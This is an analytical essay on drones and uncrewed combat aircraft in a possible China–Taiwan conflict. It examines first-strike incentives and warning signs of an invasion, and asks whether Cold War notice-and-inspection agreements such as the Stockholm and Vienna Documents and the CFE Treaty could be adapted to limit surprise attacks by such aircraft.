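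American units in the Pacific are now training with one-way attack drones, which explode on impact. In May 2026, during an exercise in the Philippines, they used the drones against targets representing Chinese amphibious vehicles (Lariosa 2026, *Taiwanese Forces Deploy American-made Attack Drones Against Maritime Targets*). In June the US Army created a Pacific command that combines drone boats and one-way attack drones with missile launchers. Its deputy commander called it a "covering force" for American and allied units (Lariosa 2026, *U.S. Army Stands Up New Command to Counter China's Area Denial Strategy*). But the command's main units have their home bases in Washington state, and the Air Force's first CCAs will be in California.

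If the drones have to cross the Pacific during a crisis, China has a reason to attack before they arrive. According to Easton, China's main military news outlet has suggested that all of Taiwan's defenders would be dead before American help reached the island, and Chinese defence experts have proposed attacking American supply lines. The United States could reduce this incentive by keeping the drones in Japan and the Philippines in peacetime, but they would then be as exposed as CCAs based there.

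Pettyjohn and Campbell argue that unless American troops are already on Taiwan, their drones must fly a long way, and long-range drones are more expensive and therefore fewer. They conclude that Taiwan should build the hellscape itself.

### Taiwan's drone orders

Taiwan's army has received about 2,000 American Altius-600 drones, which carry a nine-pound warhead up to 99 miles. In early June 2026 it fired them at targets at sea for the first time, from flatbed launchers that trucks can tow.

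The government's plans are much larger, but it has fought over them all year with the opposition-controlled legislature. In June the cabinet asked for NT$210 billion (US$6.6 billion) to buy 208,200 attack drones, 1,446 reconnaissance drones and 1,320 drone boats by the end of 2031, according to the Taiwanese news service Focus Taiwan (2026). Lawmakers had already cut locally made drones from a larger defence budget. They then passed their own act, which in principle limits spending to NT$40 billion a year for six years, and they must approve the money each year, Focus Taiwan reports.

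In September the cabinet tried again with a supplementary budget that includes NT$55.9 billion for uncrewed systems (Ha 2026, in *China & Taiwan Update, September 11, 2026*). For 2027 the cabinet plans more than 40,000 attack drones, 600 reconnaissance drones and 100 one-way drone boats, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes US$19.12 billion supplementary budget* (2026).

Taiwan's factories are far from able to fill these orders. Pettyjohn and Campbell cite an estimate that the factories can make only 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year, partly because avoiding Chinese parts raises costs. At 10,000 a year, making the 208,200 attack drones would take more than 20 years. At the government's 2028 target of 180,000 a year, it would take about 14 months.

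In the Modern War Institute's *Hellscape Defense in Taiwan*, the strategy scholar Wes Hutto doubts that Taiwan will ever build such a force. He argues that Taiwan buys fighters and submarines partly to look like a normal sovereign state, and that its parties disagree on whether China is a threat. He also cites survey evidence that Taiwanese people who trust their military are more willing to fight, and worries that replacing familiar weapons with drones could reduce that trust. The government's orders in 2026 count against his first argument, but the legislature's cuts support his second. Hutto concludes that Taiwan still needs a clear American commitment to defend it.

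### Old fighters and new drones in China

China has enlarged its air force without training pilots or building airframes by converting J-6 fighters, a type that dates from the 1960s, into attack drones. The Mitchell Institute estimates that China has stationed 200 or more of these drones at six air bases near the strait, five in Fujian province and one in Guangdong (Taipei Times, 2026).

*Satellite Imagery Suggests a New Operational Concept for China's Airpower* (Aita, 2026), a paper from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, examines the same aircraft. Commercial satellite images show J-6s parked beside modern J-16s at Longtian, a base in Fujian, and many more at Baofeng, an airfield far inland. Aita thinks Baofeng supplies the coastal bases and the J-6s would fly one-way missions. Some would crash into radars, missile batteries or airfields, and the rest would use up Taiwan's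 interceptors. He calls this a hypothesis, since the images show where the aircraft are but not how China intends to use them. China could also convert its retired J-7s and J-8s, making the force much larger.

If Taiwan fired two interceptors at each of 200 J-6s, it would use 400. Its September budget request includes NT$7.3 billion to replenish ammunition stocks that Ha describes as critically low. Pettyjohn and Campbell advise Taiwan to save its missiles for the invasion fleet rather than try to stop the opening bombardment. If it did so, the J-6s would hit more targets but use up fewer interceptors.

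In November 2026 China publicized the GJ-11 stealth combat drone's first live-fire strike and its flights alongside J-16 and J-20 fighters (Newdick (2026), in *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV*). Chinese fighter pilots now train with simulated uncrewed wingmen, according to International Business Times' *China Trains Fighter Pilots With AI Combat Drones* (2026). As recently as April 2025, a study covered by The Washington Times (2025) had judged such teamwork less mature than China's tactics for drone swarms. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025), by the American research organization CNA, warns that China could launch swarms against ships from land, sea or air.

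### The signs of an invasion

China has about two million active military personnel to Taiwan's 163,000, but it would have to bring its army across the strait. The article *Storm warning* lists preparations that American officials would expect to see, most of which appear in the table. The last row is based on the flying practice that fighter pilots need, and the right-hand column is inferred from how uncrewed aircraft work.

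| Sign | Why China would need it | What uncrewed aircraft change |
|---|---|---|
| Landing ships and requisitioned civilian vessels gather | To carry troops and supplies | Nothing |
| Blood supplies build up | To treat the wounded | Nothing for a landing, but a strike by drones alone needs little blood |
| The armed forces cancel leave | To fill their units | Fewer aircrew to recall |
| Munitions build up | To sustain the bombardment | One-way drones can wait at their bases long before a crisis |
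| Mobile command posts appear | To direct the landing | Very little |
| Pilots fly more often | To regain their skills | Uncrewed aircraft need little or no practice |

Uncrewed aircraft therefore conceal preparations for an air strike much better than preparations for an invasion. The J-6s also show how a warning sign can lose its value. Their arrival on the coast was news, but they now appear there in satellite images every week, so their presence gives no indication of when China might use them.

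Analysts disagree about how much warning the remaining signs would give. The Carnegie Endowment (2022), an American think tank, argued that there should be reliable signs if China mobilized fully for a major war, though China has not fought one since 1979. American officials quoted in *Storm warning* were less confident. They thought China could disguise many of its moves as exercises, and that clear signs, such as the stockpiling of blood, might appear only two weeks ahead.

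China holds large exercises often enough to make this a serious problem. One in December 2025 followed a dispute over American arms sales (Leung, 2025, *China stages military drills around Taiwan to warn 'external forces'*). In December 2026 Paparo said that the exercises around the island were growing in size and scope (Altman, 2026, *China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing*). The Australian Strategic Policy Institute wargamed four ways China might try to subdue Taiwan and found that smaller, routine acts of coercion may also be hard to tell from the early stages of a real attempt (*The Taiwan scenarios 2*, The Strategist).

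Suppose one large exercise in 50 is cover for an invasion. If Taiwan called up its reserves every time, 49 of every 50 mobilizations would be unnecessary, and Israel could barely bear the cost of mobilizing for three weeks in 1967. Now suppose blood stocks rise before 90 percent of invasions but only 5 percent of exercises. Seeing them rise would raise the estimated chance of an invasion from 2 percent to about 27 percent, which is alarming but still means an invasion is less likely than not. Watching an uncrewed air force that looks the same every day would not change the estimate.

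### Surprise in the air or at the beach

China would struggle to surprise Taiwan with a drone strike and also have a fleet ready to follow it. If it struck before gathering its ships, the attack would be a surprise, but Taiwan would have perhaps two weeks to call up reserves and lay mines under fire while American forces headed for the region. If it gathered its ships first, Taiwan could use those two weeks to prepare before the first missile landed. If China disguised ten of those days as an exercise, Taiwan would have four days to prepare, or three if its government hesitated for a day.

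*Target Taiwan* (2025), published by Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours military restraint, argues that China could attack so quickly that Taiwan would struggle to mine its harbours and mobilize its reserves in time. In its scenario, air, missile and drone attacks lead straight into a landing. The paper accepts that Taiwan would have some warning, and that without surprise China would face a tougher fight but might still win.

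Even a well-hidden fleet would have to make many trips. Pettyjohn and Campbell cite an estimate that the Chinese navy can land 19,000 troops at once, while the Allies landed 156,115 on the first day in Normandy in 1944. The navy would need more than eight trips to match that number. At 30 kilometres per hour a round trip takes more than 11 hours, so the ships would spend about four days at sea, not counting loading time. The navy could shorten this by using civilian vessels, but not by adding drones.

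### Who gains by moving first?

The table applies the test of lead, concealment and payoff to the moves each side could make in a crisis.

| Move | Lead | Concealment | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| China strikes with drones and missiles | Large, because Taiwan's reservists are at home | Good | Destroys bases, ships and launchers but takes no territory |
| China gathers an invasion fleet | Up to a fortnight, less if Taiwan reacts quickly | Poor, unless an exercise covers it | Possibly the whole island |
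| Taiwan calls up reserves and lays mines | Several days | Poor | A much harder landing for China, but no means of attacking it |
| The United States moves drones forward | Days to weeks | Uncertain | Also a much harder landing |

None of the moves combines a large lead, good concealment and a decisive result. China comes closest if it strikes while its fleet is ready and Taiwan believes the fleet is on exercise. Uncrewed aircraft help China by making the opening strike larger and cheaper, but they do not solve its main problem of landing and supplying an army.

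Taiwan's defensive moves could also prompt an attack. If Chinese leaders were planning an invasion, each day of Taiwanese mobilization would reduce the invasion's chance of success, so they might attack before Taiwan finished. Germany planned an immediate attack on Liège in 1914 because it similarly feared that Belgium would fortify the ground around the city. Mines are the best example of this risk in the strait. Pettyjohn and Campbell say that Taiwan should decide early whether to mine the approaches to its beaches, because Chinese aircraft would hunt its minelaying ships once war began. Yet if Taiwan laid mines in a crisis, Chinese leaders would see that their chance to invade was disappearing.

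Drones could make that decision less urgent. Pettyjohn and Campbell propose that uncrewed boats and large multirotor drones lay mines during the war and replace those that China clears. Taiwan's present mines weigh 600 to 1,000 kilograms, too heavy for most drones, so Taiwan would first have to develop mines of 50 to 100 kilograms. With these lighter mines, the government could wait longer to start laying them and still have a minefield in time.

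Low American missile stocks may already give China a motive to attack sooner, and Taiwan's drone orders, which run to 2031, add to it. Xi Jinping has reportedly told his forces to be ready to invade by 2027, but Paparo warns against treating that year as a deadline. He thinks China's confidence matters more than its formal readiness, and he says that confidence is growing.

### Scattered launchers and the pressure to fire early

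Scattering cheap launchers across Taiwan should make a first strike less rewarding, as spreading aircraft over many bases does. Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that a raid by 100 long-range attack drones and 50 Harpoon anti-ship missiles would damage about ten ships. The drones alone would hit only two or three, but combining them with missiles forces the fleet to defend against two very different threats.

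Hutto puts Taiwan's purchase of Harpoons at 400, enough for eight such raids and about 80 damaged ships if every raid did equally well. If a Chinese first strike destroyed half the missiles, Taiwan could launch four raids and damage about 40 ships. If scattering the launchers limited the loss to a tenth, it could damage about 72. The Chinese navy has more than 140 major surface warships, plus landing ships, so even 80 would be only part of the fleet. But Pettyjohn and Campbell point out that damaging ships on the first crossing matters most, because those ships cannot return for the next load.

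The opposite concern is that launchers near the coast must fire early or be destroyed. Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that China could fly at least 100 fighter sorties every two hours to search for them, or 1,200 a day. If one sortie in 100 destroyed a launcher, Taiwan would lose 168 in two weeks, and its commanders would be desperate to use the rest. If only one in 1,000 did, Taiwan would lose about 17, and its commanders could wait. The pressure to fire early therefore depends mostly on how well Taiwan hides its launchers, and a pickup truck with drones in the back is easier to hide than a flatbed launcher.

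Short-range weapons also have nothing useful to fire at until the fleet arrives. The Altius has a range of about 160 kilometres, too short to reach the Chinese coast across most of the strait. A commander who feared losing these drones could move or hide them but would gain nothing by firing first.

Pettyjohn and Campbell want attack drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres, so that Taiwan can launch them from anywhere on the island and attack the fleet from several directions. But these drones could also reach the ports where the fleet would gather and the airfields where the J-6s are parked. Taiwan might be tempted to hit the ships in harbour, and China would have a stronger reason to destroy the launchers first. By Jervis's argument, this worsens the security dilemma, because the range that protects the launchers also makes the drones useful for attack. Taiwan could limit the problem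 by buying mostly short-range drones for the last 80 kilometres of the crossing.

China's J-6s have the same weakness. They are parked in rows visible from space, so China might want to use them before an enemy struck them, as Ukraine struck Russia's bombers in Operation Spiderweb. But China had already retired these old aircraft, so losing them would be a much smaller loss than Russia's.

American launchers in Japan and the Philippines give China a harder choice. Attacking them early would protect the fleet, but it would probably bring the United States and its allies into a war they might otherwise stay out of. The United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would defend Taiwan, so China could not know beforehand whether the launchers were a threat. If China believed American intervention was certain, it would have little reason to spare them.

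### Wargames of the strait

In the wargames that Pettyjohn and Campbell summarize, China moves first with large-scale strikes, then sends its fleet across the strait and tries to break out from the beaches towards Taipei. Pettyjohn and Campbell add that an invasion would probably begin before those strikes, with attacks on satellites and computer networks. Because the scenario assumes that China decides to attack, these games provide little evidence about whether drones would tempt either side to strike first.

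For CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), Pettyjohn, Campbell and Hannah Dennis ran a tabletop exercise, a wargame that players mostly talk through, about an American war with China to defend Taiwan. According to CNAS, the exercise showed that drones would be critical to several main missions and that the geography of the strait made a significant difference. Ukraine's short-range drones can reach the front from a nearby trench, but American drones would have to cross a great deal of water. The later report calculated its figure of ten damaged ships per raid, so the figure does not allow for a Chinese commander changing tactics after the first raid.

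In a randomized test of build-up times set in the Taiwan Strait, the Chinese team would need to choose among launching a surprise drone strike and then gathering its fleet, gathering the fleet under cover of an exercise and then striking, or standing down. Meanwhile, the Taiwanese team would decide whether to mobilize.

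## Agreements to give notice of military movements

China has no obligation to tell Taiwan weeks in advance about exercises that might hide an invasion. European governments faced a similar problem in the Cold War because troops on manoeuvres near a border looked much like troops about to cross it. The OSCE, a security organization of 57 states in Europe, North America and Central Asia, says in its 2026 article *Counting weapons, building peace* that Soviet commanders misread a large NATO exercise in 1983 as possible cover for a nuclear strike and raised their alert levels.

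The remedy was to require governments to announce their exercises early and let foreigners watch them. An attacker that follows the rule gives its neighbours weeks to watch its troops and prepare, while one that ignores it still alerts them, because any large gathering of troops would be unannounced.

### The Stockholm and Vienna documents

Thirty-five states made a first attempt at such an agreement in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), the Act's rules reached only 250 kilometres into the Soviet Union. The Stockholm Document extended them to the Urals and made them much stricter. The Vienna Document, first adopted in 1990, lowered the thresholds further.

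| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 2011 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of notice | 21 | 42 | 42 |
| Exercises that need notice | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Foreign observers | Voluntary | From 17,000 troops | From 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Inspections on demand | None | Up to three a year in each country | Up to three a year, plus visits to check declared units |

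Stockholm also made it hard to improvise a very large exercise. A state could hold one with more than 40,000 troops only if it had announced it by 15 November of the previous year, and one with more than 75,000 only if it had given notice a year before that. A government that decided during a crisis to mass that many troops could not call it an exercise without breaking the agreement.

Inspection was the hardest part to negotiate, and the Soviet Union accepted it only in the late summer of 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that diplomats spent many hours on the procedures, to ensure that inspectors would fly exactly where they wanted. Under the *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), issued by the CSCE (now the OSCE), a state had to answer an inspection request within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors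 within 36 hours. The inspectors then had 48 hours in the area. In August 1987 an American team carried out the first inspection, near Minsk.

The inspection procedure took about three and a half days. If a neighbour asked for an inspection on the first day of a two-week mobilization, it would have the inspectors' findings about ten days before the mobilization was complete. In 1914, governments had to rely on rumours, spies and red posters in the streets to learn that a neighbour was mobilizing.

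The rules had two gaps that matter for air forces. A state that held an exercise without warning its own troops had to notify other states only when the exercise began, and had to invite observers only if it lasted more than 72 hours. A state also did not have to give notice of an exercise by its air force alone, and it had to report aircraft taking part in a notifiable exercise only if they were to fly at least 200 sorties.

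The Vienna Document added a yearly exchange of information about forces, budgets and defence plans. It also let a state ask another to explain unusual military movements, with a reply required within 48 hours. An early version came closest to a rule about mobilization itself by requiring states to report planned call-ups that would add more than 1,000 troops to a combat unit for more than three weeks.

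### How the notice rules decayed

Russia exploited gaps in these agreements. In February 2014 it announced a surprise exercise of about 150,000 troops the day before its forces seized the parliament in Crimea. For the Zapad exercise of 2017, Russia and Belarus declared about 12,700 troops, just under the threshold for observers, though Western governments suspected many more were taking part. In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to demand an explanation for the Russian army on its border, and Russia did not give one. Since 2023 Russia has also withheld the yearly information on its forces that the document requires.

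Satellites showed Russia's build-up for months before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, but governments disagreed about what Russia intended. A notice rule can help governments detect troop movements sooner, though they must still judge whether the troops will attack.

The document has not kept up with technology either. The OSCE's *Key documents* notes that states are to hold a special meeting about it at least every five years, yet the 2011 version is still current. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) covers the conduct of Armenia, Kyrgyzstan, Russia and Uzbekistan under it. In March 2026 the United States (2026) told the OSCE that it supported modernizing the document. Two months later, in the U.S. Mission to the OSCE's *U.S. Statement for the Forum for Security Co-operation* (2026), an American diplomat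 said the document still served its purpose and that states would discuss emerging technologies "when the time is right".

### A ceiling on the weapons of surprise attack

While notice rules deal with concealment, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (*CFE Treaty*, 1990) addressed the size of an attacker's lead and what the attacker could do with it. In its preamble, the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, committed themselves to eliminating the capability for surprise attack. They capped equipment across Europe at 40,000 tanks, 60,000 armoured combat vehicles, 40,000 artillery pieces, 13,600 combat aircraft and 4,000 attack helicopters. Each alliance could have half, which ended the Warsaw Pact's large lead in tanks.

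The treaty also limited readiness. Each alliance could keep only 16,500 of its 20,000 tanks in active units. The rest had to stay in declared depots, and their owner had to give 42 days' notice before removing them. Regional limits kept tanks and artillery from massing in the centre of Europe. Aircraft had no regional limits, because they can cross the continent in hours.

Governments could check one another's figures. NTI, an American research organization, describes inspection quotas, including some inspections at undeclared sites, and a ban on hiding equipment from satellites. By the mid-1990s the members had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons.

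The CFE Treaty was designed for two alliances, one of which dissolved in 1991. NATO states refused to ratify a 1999 revision until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and left in November 2023. NATO's members then suspended the treaty. The US suspension took effect on 7 December, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *USA suspends fulfillment of obligations under CFE Treaty from Dec 7*.

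A similar but smaller agreement still works. After the war in Bosnia, the former enemies accepted limits on tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The OSCE reports that they destroyed more than 6,500 heavy weapons by November 1997 and more than 10,000 by 2026, and that inspectors have made over 830 visits. They began this when they deeply distrusted each other, which suggests that states can count each other's weapons without first trusting each other. But the war was over, and foreign officials ran the inspections for years.

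### What a rule for uncrewed aircraft would have to count

Suppose two neighbours, North and South, want a notice rule for uncrewed aircraft, and North has 500 jets like the American CCAs. Counting troops would not work. If 30 people can look after 24 aircraft, as the plans for the unit at Beale suggest they might, 625 people can look after all 500. That is less than a twentieth of Stockholm's troop threshold. Counting flights would not work either, because these aircraft hardly fly in peacetime.

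The neighbours would have to count the aircraft and record where they are. A jet that can fight 700 miles from its base is no immediate threat from 2,000 miles away. North might therefore declare that it keeps 200 jets within 700 miles of South, and promise 42 days' notice before adding more than 50 within that distance.

If North broke its promise, 100 jets could fly 1,400 miles to the forward bases in about three hours. Inspectors on Stockholm's timetable would arrive a day and a half after South asked for them, so South would need cameras or resident inspectors at the bases. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors were stationed for years outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk.

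Shelters make the counting harder because they hide aircraft from satellites. Random checks would solve much of this problem. Suppose North has hidden 30 jets in a base's 60 shelters, all of which it has declared empty. Inspectors who open five at random have a 97 percent chance of finding at least one jet. If North has hidden only six, the chance falls to 42 percent, but six jets would matter much less. Inspectors would need more rights than they had under Stockholm, which did not let them enter military installations or look inside aircraft.

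South could not count software, but it might not need to. If it assumes that every jet within range is ready to fly and able to attack, the number of those jets is the most it could face in a first wave. A software update could make each jet more effective, but not add to their number. This assumption would overstate the danger if many jets were under repair, and South might buy more weapons than it needed.

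In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto (2025), who works at the OSCE, similarly argues that agreements should cover hardware, but for different reasons. Miotto thinks states will not let rivals inspect their software, and that nobody yet knows how to verify it reliably. If a state sends an AI-guided drone to its border, its neighbours may also care more about why the drone is there than about how well it works.

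The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) would arguably have covered armed, uncrewed collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), because it defined a combat aircraft by its wings and weapons and did not mention a pilot.

This approach does not work for small drones. CFE inspectors had no right to enter rooms with doors less than two metres wide, because a tank could not fit through them, but a crate of FPV drones could. Operation Spiderweb needed only 150 such drones, and Ukraine says it makes ten million a year. A count of factory output accurate to 0.1% could still miss 10,000 drones, enough for 66 such operations. The neighbours could agree to announce and count their large aircraft, but against small drones they would have to rely on guards, searches and solid shelters.

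### Proposals for autonomous weapons

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an Autonomous Incidents Agreement in a 2021 paper for CNAS, which Miotto cites. They modeled it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required the US and Soviet navies to keep a safe distance, not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, and to give three to five days' notice of dangerous activities at sea. It did not limit how many ships either side had. The two navies met regularly to review incidents.

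An agreement on autonomous systems could set rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave near those of a rival. Each side could see whether the other was following the rules without inspecting any software. Such an agreement would suit the kind of crisis Leys imagined, in which an American wingman rams a Chinese drone. It would not address a rival readying hundreds of aircraft at its own bases.

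Miotto wants states to adapt parts of the Vienna Document voluntarily, because he thinks they are unlikely to amend it soon. They could share budgets and purchasing plans for weapons that use AI, show new types to foreign officials, and use the existing contact points to explain accidents quickly. He leaves out observers at exercises because governments would find them too intrusive. Sharing purchasing plans would give rivals years of warning about a larger force, which could ease the fears that lead to preventive war or, if the plans were ambitious, confirm them. None of his measures would reveal a surge in forces that takes only days.

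*Trust by Design?* (2025), a Canadian policy brief, calls for confidence-building measures between the United States and China in particular. The need may be greatest between these two countries, since neither the Vienna Document nor the CFE treaty ever covered the Taiwan Strait.

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. The endorsing states agree to test military AI throughout its life, train the people who use it, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not binding, has no inspections, and mainly addresses malfunctions and misuse.

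### The UN talks in November 2026

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. In October 2026 Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft agreement by 2028. Seven countries had wanted a draft in 2027. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on 29 October, and presents the vote as evidence of broad support for controls.

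The outcome of the conference in Geneva three weeks later did not reflect that support. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed five years of talks about optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). On 21 November the delegates agreed to spend two years discussing rules that might or might not be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross had asked for binding rules within a year. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* that the treaty's 128 member countries will keep talking until 2028 because Russia blocked formal negotiations.

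| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Numbers of weapons | Readiness and movements | Human control over targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Document | In force, but Russia ignores much of it | Reported, not limited | Yes, mainly for land forces | No |
| CFE treaty | Suspended by NATO members; Russia has left | Limited | Partly, through its storage rules | No |
| Autonomous Incidents Agreement | Proposal | No | Only behaviour near a rival's forces | No |
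| Political declaration | Voluntary | No | No | Partly, through oversight and training |
| UN talks | To continue until 2028 | No | No | Yes |

The newer efforts thus mostly concern how machines choose and attack targets, while the agreements on counting forces and giving notice of their movements are decaying.

A strict rule on human control could still limit numbers indirectly, by tying the size of a force to its supply of trained people. The effect would be small for aircraft like CCAs, because if one pilot can direct six, 84 pilots are enough for 500. It would be much larger for small drones if each needed its own operator to choose the target, because an army could then launch only as many as its crews could fly. Letting software choose the targets would remove that limit, and the army could launch as many drones as its factories could make.
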